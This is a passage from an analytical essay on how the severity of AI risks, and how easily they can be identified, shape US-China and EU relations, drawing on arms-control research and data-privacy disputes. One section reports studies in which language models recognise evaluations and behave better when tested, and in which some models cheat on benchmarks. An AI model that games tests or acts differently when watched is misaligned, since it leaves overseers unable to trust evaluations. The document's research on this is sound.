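Some cases will still be close. Suppose an analyst has to rate the United States and China on driverless taxis in operation. Most crashes involve one or two cars and would cause substantial harm at worst. But a faulty update could reach a whole fleet on the same day, and an attacker who took control of the fleet might kill hundreds of people.

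Here the analyst should first try classifying a narrower unit. Fifty taxis in one suburb are lower risk, but fifty thousand under a single control system are probably higher risk if researchers have shown that an attacker could take over such a system.

If the case is still unclear, the analyst can rate it both ways and carry both ratings through the rest of the method. The doubt matters only if the two ratings lead to different policies. The analyst should then report both and name the fact that would decide between them, such as whether the operator can stop every car at once. Adding a middle level would be less helpful, because most of the hard cases would end up in it and the analyst would still have to decide what to do about them.

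Choosing the higher risk rating when in doubt is not always wise. A military planner may want to do so because an unnecessary hotline costs little, but a trade official who did the same could end up restricting harmless products.

Every rating also needs a date. TC260 has published a new framework every year since 2024, and the latest has a separate section on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the interview carried by 杭州网, Wen said this was because agents' online actions now affect the physical world. A rating given to office software before it could act on its own may already be too low.

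## Rating how readily a risk can be identified

Qi defines risk identifiability as how likely it is that someone can identify a specific risk. Equally dangerous uses of AI can differ greatly in how easily anyone can find the danger before it does harm. When a risk is hard to identify, governments are less sure what they face and worry more about their security, so Qi expects them to cooperate less.

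### What makes a risk easy or hard to find

Easily identified risks usually come from the technology itself. If a program misreads scanned forms, it will probably do so in the laboratory too, where engineers can correct it before release. Qi describes such risks as direct, early, simple and short-term. The fault leads to the harm in few steps and tends to appear soon.

Hard-to-identify risks are indirect, interactive, complex and long-term. They arise when a system works among people, places and other machines. Suppose two hostile countries each use software to watch for signs of attack. One country's software recommends a higher alert after a routine exercise, the other's treats that alert as a sign of war, and both sides keep raising their readiness. Each program could have passed all its own engineers' tests, because nobody could test the two together. The risk from a decision aid for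 officers can be just as hard to identify. Its advice may be sound in every trial, and the danger may come years later, when the officers have stopped checking it.

Different checks suit different sources of risk:

| Source of risk | What could go wrong | Checks that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Flawed code leads to wrong decisions | System tests and performance evaluations before release |
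| Data | Private records leak | Security audits (encryption also prevents some leaks) |
| Hardware and software | A part fails or an attacker gets in | Stability tests and continuous monitoring |
| New surroundings | A system works in one place and fails in another | Tests in many different environments |
| Several systems together | They affect one another in unexpected ways | Joint trials and simulations, though early results are unreliable |
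| Society | Habits or opinions change gradually | Long-term monitoring, repeated feedback and complex simulations |

These checks raise the rating if they work early enough for someone to act on the result. If researchers need ten years of data to find that a tutoring program harms children's reading, a generation of pupils will have used it by then, so the risk still counts as hard to identify. Qi sets no numerical cut-off, but a workable rule is to give the higher rating when an existing check would probably find the risk before serious harm occurs.

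Qi considers identifiability closer to an objective standard than risk level is, because it depends mainly on the technology and how people use it, while values and politics affect how serious a government thinks a harm is. This is broadly right, since two competent laboratories that run the same test should get similar results, but the EU and the United States may never agree on how bad a data leak is. However, a developer with full access to a model can find faults that an outside auditor would miss, so the analyst should say whose access the rating assumes.

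The rating can also change. Qi expects better tools and more data to make some risks easier to identify, which could shift two rivals away from racing and towards joint precautions. A new ability can have the opposite effect if it appears before anyone knows how to test it.

### Finding a fault, seeing a rival's system and verifying a promise

Identifying a risk can mean finding a fault in a technology, seeing what a rival has built, or verifying that a rival is keeping a promise. Suppose China builds an uncrewed patrol boat with software that picks targets, and promises that a sailor on shore will approve every shot.

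| Question | Answer for the patrol boat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone find the fault? | Mostly yes | Its engineers can run the software on thousands of images and count how often it mistakes a fishing boat for a warship |
| Can the United States see what China has built? | Partly | Satellites can count the boats in harbour but cannot show how good the software is |
| Can the United States verify the promise? | No | Inspectors could watch a sailor approve each shot, and the navy could remove that step the next day with a software update |

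A rival state's laboratories can download an open-weight language model and test it thoroughly, but they cannot tell which armies are using it.

Qi's definition covers only finding the fault, but Qi argues that hard-to-identify risks lead to races because governments doubt each other's intentions and ability to manage risk. A good laboratory test of the patrol boat would not settle such American doubts unless China shared the results and the United States believed them. The analyst should therefore base the rating on the fault alone and note separately what each state can see and verify. Those notes may explain why two governments do not behave as the rating would predict.

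More sight is not always safer, either, since some models of technology races predict that knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger.

### Can a state tell what a weapon is for?

Long before modern AI, political scientists studied how well states can tell what each other's weapons are for. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether offensive weapons differ from defensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so a neighbour has little reason to fear it, whereas a tank can be used for attack or defence.

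The worst combination is when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Even a peaceful state then has to buy weapons that frighten its neighbours, and it gains by striking first if war seems close. If defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons differ, a state can protect itself without threatening anybody. The other two combinations are less clear-cut. When defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states may still feel secure enough to avoid an arms race. When attack has the advantage but the weapons differ, an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions, so its neighbours at least get a warning.

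Jervis supports this argument with historical examples, which show that beliefs can matter as much as facts. Before the First World War, European governments thought the attacker would win quickly, so they prepared to move first. Trench warfare proved them wrong, but they had already acted on the belief.

AI makes it harder to distinguish offensive systems from defensive ones. Similar image-recognition software could help a missile hit an airfield or help the airfield's defenders shoot the missile down. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, a government may not know whether a rival's system is military at all.

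In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use "distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's appearance, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it to military use. Their other variable is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, states need more inspections to catch cheating. High integration makes each inspection riskier, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others.

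They compared 24 technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | States reached agreements fairly freely |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, including ones with intrusive inspections |
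| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Satellites moved into this group during the 1970s. Early military and scientific satellites had been different enough for American intelligence to tell them apart. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Washington and Moscow tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the agreement to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration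 told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

Civilian nuclear power was just as hard to tell from its military counterpart, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. In 1967 an American official noted that the United States could often locate such plants by itself but usually could not know what went on inside without inspecting them. States accepted inspections because nuclear plants were separate from most other industries and military forces, so an inspector in an enrichment plant would learn little about, for example, the country's tanks.

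Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because signs of military use would lie deep inside the software and AI will spread through nearly everything armies and companies do. They think states may do better to limit behaviour rather than possession, even though a state might then discover a violation only after the damage is done.

This is a serious warning, but it generalises from five cases, and the two researchers graded the technologies themselves. It also applies better to some promises than others. Checking compliance with a ban on military AI would require states to look inside a great many systems, whereas checking a rule against attacking hospitals with AI-guided drones might need only evidence from the hospital.

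### Inspections that reveal too much

Even an honest state may refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. Suppose the two agree that the first will not arm, and rely on spies and satellites alone. The agreement can last only if cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

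The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose. S is the value both states together save by having an agreement, λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period (after which everyone knows about it), and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is what the programme costs. δ makes gains in the next period count for slightly less than gains now.

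Let δ be 0.9, λ 0.2, S 2 and k 0.1. If G is 5, the agreement needs a detection chance of about 31 percent. If the weapons are more valuable and G is 8, it needs about 68 percent.

Inspectors might detect violations reliably enough where spies and satellites cannot. But they may also learn where the inspected state keeps other weapons, or how weak its defences are. Suppose that state can safely allow at most a 50 percent chance of detection, because anything higher would reveal enough to tempt its rival to attack. If the rival needs at least 68 percent, no agreement is possible. If the inspected state could safely allow 80 percent, any chance between 68 and 80 percent would work.

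The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could allow almost perfect monitoring without weakening its security.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded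 in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch quickly from making airliners to making bombers. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

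Better-designed inspections can check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on those terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Some proposals for verifying AI agreements also aim to confirm compliance without exposing sensitive details.

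The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases are important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspection caused all the spending. The Iraqi recordings are stronger evidence because the people who refused access can be heard discussing this danger.

Vaynman co-wrote both articles, but they explain one of the main successes differently. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but limited their missiles in the 1970s without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets themselves. The Soviets had used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but later put their missiles in underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads.

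If better monitoring was enough to make agreement on rockets possible, new monitoring tools could make agreements on AI possible even while military and civilian AI look alike. But if the rockets had to change first, tools alone may not help. Both changes happened at about the same time, so this case doesn't show whether better monitoring would have been enough.

### When the country makes the difference

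Governments also react differently to the same technology in different countries. The United States worries less about Taiwan's lead in making advanced chips than about China's progress. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that the reaction depends partly on how much the state controls private companies and how closely civilian industry works with the military. If state control is tight and that cooperation is close, a foreign government cannot be confident that a civilian buyer will keep a technology out of military hands.

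Kot traces the effect through American export rules. In 1996 the United States let Chinese buyers import computers without a licence up to a certain level of power, and the limit was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. In October 2022 it largely stopped relying on that distinction for the most advanced chips and restricted sales to the whole country. The number of Chinese organisations on an American trade blacklist for supporting China's military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025.

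The blacklist is better evidence of American suspicion than of military ties. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from a separate list of Chinese military companies after they challenged their listing in court. Kot accepts that fear of China could have caused both the suspicion and the restrictions, and that one country's history is not enough to rule this out. In the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was a common enemy, the United States sold China some military equipment. It was willing to help both civilian and military buyers, so it did not need to tell them apart.

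In this classification, Kot's argument applies to what a rival can see and verify. A Chinese company's ties to the army do not make a fault in its software harder to find.

### How much a test result should change a belief

A test can exist and still tell a government very little. Suppose one AI deployment in ten is dangerous. A good test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. A weak test flags 60 percent and 40 percent. Out of 1,000 deployments, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the results would be:

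| | Good test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous deployments flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Safe deployments flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Chance that a flagged deployment is dangerous | 50% | 14% |
| Chance that an unflagged deployment is dangerous | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

chance of danger after a flag = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of deployments that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous ones the test flags, and f is the share of safe ones it flags. For the good test, this is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 percent.

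A regulator who acted on every flag from the weak test would stop six safe deployments for each dangerous one. Running more tests would help if their errors were independent, but tests this weak would have to flag a deployment six times in a row to raise the chance of danger above 50 percent. With the good test, a second independent flag would raise that chance to 90 percent.

Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same test result. If one starts out believing that 1 deployment in 100 is dangerous, a flag from the good test should raise its estimate of the chance that the flagged deployment is dangerous to about 8 percent. The government that started at 10 percent should now estimate 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they may still disagree about whether to stop the deployment.

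### How well testers can evaluate frontier models

In 2026 testers can measure many specific abilities of frontier models, such as Kimi K3's cyber skills. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the skill, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. High scores can mislead too, because some models have cheated to get them.

It is harder still to learn how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

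A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to break rules secretly. The rate at which one model did so fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models also behaved better when their reasoning described the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

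Both studies used older models, but the problem has continued with newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 governments and international organisations, warned in February that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

A clean result can become much less reliable when systems recognise the test. Suppose that half of the dangerous deployments in the earlier example recognise the good test and then behave like safe ones. The test now flags only 50 percent of the dangerous deployments, and the chance that an unflagged deployment is dangerous rises from 1.2 percent to 5.8 percent, almost as high as with the weak test. Repeating the test would not help much if the same systems recognised it every time. Testers can make their tests more like ordinary work, examine a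 model's internal activity and keep watching after release, but none of these methods can yet reliably show that a model is safe.

An analyst should therefore rate a particular risk rather than the model as a whole. Testers can fairly easily identify whether a model can find known flaws in a bank's software, because they can plant the flaws and count how many it finds. It is much harder to identify whether thousands of copies of the same model will cause trouble after months of work alongside other companies' agents, even if the model passed the bank's test.

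## Placing a relation in one of four types

Qi combines the two ratings in a table. An analyst who has rated a relation finds its cell and gets a prediction of how the parties will behave.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulatory risk control (negative cooperation) | Joint development (positive cooperation) |
| **Harder to identify** | Racing and confrontation (a tendency to conflict) | Cautious separation (limited contact and a drift towards decoupling) |

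Qi's general rule is that identifiability tilts a relation towards cooperation or estrangement, and the risk level determines how strongly. If two governments can both identify a danger, they can agree on what threatens them and may even come to trust each other. If neither can identify it, each is more likely to misread what the other is doing.

The severity of harm is a good guide to the strength of a relation when risks are hard to identify, because more severe harm turns wary distance into open rivalry. It is a weaker guide when risks are easy to identify, because more severe harm then also changes the purpose of the cooperation. Two enemies with a nuclear hotline have a great deal at stake, but they may have far less contact than two countries whose factories share maintenance software. Regulatory risk control is therefore not necessarily a closer relationship than joint development.

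Qi describes all four types as tendencies, so one exception would not refute the theory. But a theory that could fit any behaviour would be useless, so before looking at what the parties do, the analyst should write down what the predicted type would look like and what would count against the prediction.

### Regulatory risk control

A severe danger that both sides can see gives even hostile governments a reason to act together. They can do so without trusting each other's aims, as long as each believes that the danger is real and that the other would also prefer to avoid it.

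Qi expects such governments to try to avoid misjudgments and unsafe operation by keeping their leaders in contact, sharing information, agreeing on emergency procedures and setting common rules on matters such as data and the openness of algorithms. The classification would look wrong if both governments had known about the danger for years and set up no channel or rule, if they had set up a hotline that nobody answered, or if their agreements turned out to be mainly about trade.

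That last problem affects Qi's main civilian example, the agreement on data flows between the European Union and Japan. Developers need large amounts of data to train AI, which companies often store or process abroad. Qi treats leaks of personal data as a higher risk that audits can help identify. Because European and Japanese standards have grown more alike, Qi counts the agreement as cooperation to reduce privacy risks.

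The terms of the agreement suggest a different purpose, and most of it is positive cooperation. According to the European Parliament's summary, *EU/Japan Economic Partnership Agreement* (2024), neither side may require companies to keep or process data on its territory, or to get its approval before sending data to the other side. Each side may still decide how strictly to protect privacy. When the agreement took effect on 1 July 2024, the European Commission's *EU-Japan deal on data flows enters into force* (2024) promised benefits to companies in finance, transport, machinery and online trade, and called the deal a signal against "digital protectionism". The law firm Hunton adds, in *New Data Flow Agreement Between the EU and Japan Enters into Force*, that the agreement focuses on non-personal data.

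An earlier arrangement fits Qi's type better. In 2019 the EU and Japan each accepted that the other protected personal data adequately, which let companies send it freely between them. The safeguards were a condition of the trade, but the trade mattered too. The two regulators still describe the arrangement as the world's largest area of free and safe data flows in the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025). MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025) reports that they finished talks in September 2025 on extending it from private companies to universities and research.

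An analyst could deal with this mixture by choosing a narrower unit, such as the relation between the EU and Japan over diagnostic software that a Japanese company trains on European patients' records. The rules protecting the records are negative cooperation, and any joint work on the software is positive cooperation. The analyst can then judge each separately.

Even a perfect fit would prove little, because the EU and Japan are friendly trading partners that would probably cooperate whatever the risk. The EU has since made a similar arrangement with Brazil, which should increase digital trade and reduce companies' costs, according to eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*. The arrangement complements trade agreements that the EU signed with the South American bloc Mercosur in January 2026. Cooperation between rivals would be stronger evidence that a shared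 danger was the cause, because rivals have fewer other reasons to work together.

### Joint development

If the possible harm is limited and ordinary checks can find it, neither side risks much by working with the other. Both may gain from a larger market, more data and each other's engineers. Qi expects joint research funds, technical exchanges and open markets in fields such as economic development and epidemic forecasting.

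One of Qi's examples is a digital factory project between China and Germany, whose partners share standards and methods for using machine learning to improve production and predict machine failures. The source is the German company Siemens's own account of its plant in Nanjing, which is good evidence that a company found the work profitable but weaker evidence of what the two governments wanted.

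A government that shut out foreign investors or researchers from such a field would contradict the prediction, and the analyst would need to find out why. If the government wanted to protect local jobs, something other than risk was driving the relation, which the theory does not account for. If it feared that the factory's data could reveal military production, it had rated the harm higher than the analyst did.

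Low risk also doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate. Two countries may have no joint projects on AI for video games because nobody expects to make money from them. The theory can help explain why cooperation is safe enough to attempt, but the analyst has to find out from other sources what the parties would gain.

### Racing and confrontation

When a use of AI could do severe harm and the danger is hard to identify, two rival governments can't be sure what each other's systems will do, whether the other can control its system, or whether the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Waiting for better information could be dangerous, so each government strengthens its own forces and tries to restrict what the other can buy.

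Qi expects this most in uses that matter to national security as a whole, such as military command and combat decisions. Observers should see both governments spending more, tightening controls on technology and competing for resources and partners, which can divide other countries into blocs.

Higher spending alone is poor evidence of a race, because an army may be replacing old equipment or its suppliers may have lobbied successfully. The evidence is stronger if one government announces a programme soon after the other's breakthrough and gives that breakthrough as the reason, though officials may exaggerate a rival's progress to win a larger budget. The prediction would be doubtful if the two governments largely ignored each other's progress, or if they agreed on strict limits and kept to them while the danger was still hard to identify.

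### Cautious separation

When the risk is lower and hard to identify, no urgent threat brings the two governments together, and neither can be sure how cooperation might hurt it later. Qi expects them to limit contact, protect their data and technology, and avoid depending on each other. Over time, their systems may become incompatible and their rules difficult to coordinate.

Qi's example is culture and entertainment. A music app that recommends a bad song does almost no harm. But if foreign software chose most of what Europeans heard and watched, it might gradually change which languages singers used or which films could find an audience, and no test before release could measure that. Qi expects governments to respond by favouring local technology, and cites two European policies. Creative Europe funds culture and the media. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, regulates online platforms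 and requires them to be more open about how they recommend content. Qi thinks it also encourages algorithms that suit European values.

Neither policy is strong evidence of separation. The EU created Creative Europe in 2014, well before generative AI was in wide use, so worry about generative AI can't have been the reason. The Digital Services Act applies to European platforms as well as foreign ones, and foreign platforms that follow the rules can stay. Knowing how an American app chooses songs might even make Europeans more comfortable using it. The law also covers much more than entertainment, including political content, whose risk an analyst might rate higher.

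Better evidence would be a rule that favored European recommendation software over foreign software, or a broadcaster that rejected a good foreign system because it feared depending on the supplier. Without such evidence, an analyst can easily mistake indifference for caution. Two countries that have never discussed music software have limited contact, but that may be because neither has thought about it.

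### When the parties rate the harm differently

The table assumes that both parties rate the harm equally. According to Qi, if they rate it differently and the risk is easy to identify, the party that rates the harm lower tends to seek cooperation, while the other tries to protect itself. They then find it hard to agree on standards, what information to share, or how to regulate together.

Qi's example is data security, which the EU and China treat as a serious risk and regulate strictly. The United States has left more to industry, although some American states have stricter rules. A company working in all three places has to satisfy three sets of requirements.

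The clearest dispute has been over sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, where many European companies use cloud services. EU law lets personal data move freely to another country only if that country protects it adequately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has accepted American protection as adequate three times since 2000, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the first two decisions.

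The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the second decision, called Privacy Shield, because American law did not limit intrusions on personal data in a way "essentially equivalent" to EU law (quoted in JD Supra). The judgment, announced in the Court's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), still let companies use standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

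The United States then changed its rules. In October 2022 President Biden issued an order limiting intelligence agencies' collection of data, and the government created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. In July 2023 the Commission accepted these changes and approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's 2023 decision that US data protection was adequate, and in September 2025 the court refused. It found that the US review court's judges were independent enough because the US government could dismiss them only for valid reasons (Pingen and Wahl, 2025, *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*). It also found that American agencies did not need permission before collecting data in bulk if a court could review the collection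 afterwards. But the ruling covered only the protection that existed when the Commission made its decision, according to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on four grounds. One is that the US president can secretly change the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

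Another problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. The campaign group noyb, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relied on the FTC and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. The group's honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements.

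In November 2026 the framework was still in force and covered more than 3,700 organisations (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The American official in charge of it said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and a European Commission official mostly agreed. But the EU's data protection board had asked for a review in July, Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge, and the Court of Justice had not yet decided Latombe's appeal. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash 2025) called the framework politically fragile, and the events of 2026 seem to support that judgment.

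Much of this fits Qi's prediction. The United States rated the harm lower than the EU did and wanted the data to keep moving, so it made concessions, while the EU set conditions. But the European Commission wanted all three arrangements, and judges and campaigners brought down two of them. The disagreement is therefore partly within the EU, and an analyst who names the EU as a party should say which of its institutions made the rating.

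Different ratings of the harm also seem unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. American agencies collect the data for the security of the United States, while Europeans bear most of the loss of privacy. The two sides could agree exactly on how bad that loss is and still disagree about whether to allow the surveillance, because only one gains much from it.

The risk is also somewhat hard to identify. An auditor can find out whether a company protects its records well, but a European has no way of knowing whether an American agency has secretly searched them. This is a problem of verification. Europeans have to rely on judges and regulators in Washington to check a promise they can't check themselves, which is why so much of the argument is about whether those judges and regulators are independent.

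If a risk is hard to identify and the parties rate the harm differently, Qi expects unequal precautions to make them suspicious of each other. Suppose two rival navies use AI to defend their ships against drones. One believes that a mistake could start a war, so it requires an officer to approve every shot. The other expects to lose a few drones at worst and lets the software fire by itself. The cautious navy may take its rival's speed as preparation for a surprise attack. If the cautious navy proposes that both sides require an officer's approval, the other may suspect a trick to slow its defences. They cannot settle the argument with a test, because nobody can try the two systems together. Qi sees a similar danger in American and Russian differences over autonomous weapons.

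### Comparing what American and Chinese institutions write

To find out whether two parties rate a harm alike, an analyst can start with what they have published. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages. The documents, most from 2023 or later, included national laws, policies and standards, two draft Chinese AI laws by legal scholars, and papers from leading AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country's institutions told audiences at home.

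The team went through each document line by line and labelled 430 quotations by the risk or method of governance discussed, using an adapted version of a list from Georgetown University. For each topic, two researchers separately judged how far the American and Chinese positions overlapped, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views. The team did not calculate how often its members labelled passages the same way, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on who did the labelling.

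| Risk | Overlap | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't see how a system works | Strong | Both sides want companies to give users more information |
| Unreliable systems | Strong | Both define reliability in similar ways, and a Chinese standard requires specific tests |
| Failure in unusual conditions | Moderate | Both raise it, but may not define it identically |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Both mention race, sex and religion, but some Chinese tests may miss biases that matter abroad |
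| Decisions that nobody can explain | Moderate | Americans are more hopeful about solutions |
| Dangerous abilities | Moderate | Both mention chemical weapons and hacking, but Americans write more about systems escaping human control |
| Weak cybersecurity | Moderate | Both want to stop thieves copying models, and Chinese sources write more about flaws in the surrounding software |
| Loss of privacy | Weak | Most of the evidence pointed to different views or emphases |

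The weak overlap on privacy fits Qi's claim that Washington and Beijing rate data risks differently. But Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed agreement in laws not specifically about AI, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

Moderate overlap can hide a practical disagreement. On chemical weapons, the American policy was based on how much AI would add to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A chatbot that repeated a dangerous recipe from a public website might fail the Chinese test but pass the American one, because the attacker could have found the recipe anyway. The two governments would have to agree on what to measure before they could share results. The institute later renamed the category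 to refer to red lines, which may mean the approaches are moving closer.

The sample is also lopsided, with 30 Chinese documents and only 14 American ones. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from a 2023 order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since revoked. Almost half of the Chinese quotations came from companies. Some of the agreement between the two countries is therefore agreement between Biden's White House and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which don't decide how China deals with the United States.

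Even a balanced sample would show only what institutions were willing to publish, not whether officials enforce the rules or what they think in private. A government that mentions a risk may still consider it minor, so governments can discuss the same risks without agreeing on how severe they are. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss.

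Their recommendations resemble Qi's division between negative and positive cooperation. They suggest that the two governments discuss how to test for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Separate talks on technical standards would cover the safety of commercial products, which companies in both countries increasingly sell abroad.

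Surveys could measure severity ratings more directly if they asked comparable people in each country the same questions. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues included too few Asian experts for that comparison.

### How a relation moves between types

Better tests can lead states that are racing to take joint precautions instead, and Qi expects they could also lead two countries that were keeping their distance to start joint projects. A new ability can raise the risk.

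The type of relation can depend on whether a dangerous ability or a reliable test for it comes first. Suppose two countries jointly develop a tool that finds faults in hospital software. The possible harm is limited, and engineers can measure the tool's accuracy. Then a new version turns out to be capable of breaking into the control systems of power stations. If testers can already measure that ability reliably, the table predicts regulatory risk control, so the partners might stop sharing code but agree to warn each other about accidents. If the ability arrives two years before a reliable test, the table predicts a race during those two years.

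Once the test exists, the table predicts regulatory risk control in both cases, although the two relations have very different histories. After two years of racing, each country may have a secret programme, officials whose jobs depend on it and good reason to distrust the other. The analyst should therefore record the earlier type as well as the present one.

A better test may also change nothing if only one side has it or the other doesn't believe the results. Because governments move slowly, the analyst should decide in advance how long to wait. If both governments accepted a new test and were still racing five years later with no sign of joint precautions, that would be evidence against the prediction.

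One government may also change its rating of the harm before the other does, as Beijing's delayed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model suggests. During the delay, governments that will eventually agree can behave as if their disagreement were lasting.

Politics can change a relation even when the technology stays the same. For example, *Trump v. Slaughter* gave Europeans a new reason to doubt American oversight of their data. An analyst who watched only for new models and better tests would have missed this change.

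The relation can also change the rating, although in Qi's theory the relation follows from the rating. Friendly countries can run their systems together to find out how they interact, whereas hostile countries usually can't. Some risks may therefore be hard to identify because the countries are already rivals. To check which came first, an analyst can look for cases where a test for a risk became available for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, such as a discovery in a university laboratory, and see whether the governments then changed their behaviour.

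## Worked case: nuclear command and autonomous weapons

"Military AI" includes both software that could order a nuclear strike and software that steers a small drone into a truck. The United States and China have made a joint promise about nuclear launch while spending heavily on armed drones. An analyst who rates the two uses separately can see why a government might make that promise and still fund armed drones.

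| | Nuclear launch | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and China | United States and China |
| Technology | Software able to send or approve a launch order | Recognition and navigation software on armed drones |
| Use | Deciding to fire nuclear weapons | Choosing and attacking targets in a conventional war |
| Stage | Deployment (hypothetical, since neither government says it has such a system) | Deployment, with some systems in operation |
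| Risk level | Higher: one mistake could kill millions | Higher: a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers |
| Identifiability | Easier: each state can check whether a person must act before a launch | Harder: nobody can test two rivals' systems together |
| Predicted type | Regulatory risk control | Racing and confrontation |

### Why the danger of automated launch is easy to identify

Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on high clouds had probably triggered the false alarm. A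 system that launched automatically on warning might have started a nuclear war on either occasion.

Better software would make false alarms rarer, but they would still accumulate over time. A program that wrongly reported an attack on one day in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm every 27 years. Two rivals that each used such a program could expect about two between them in the same period.

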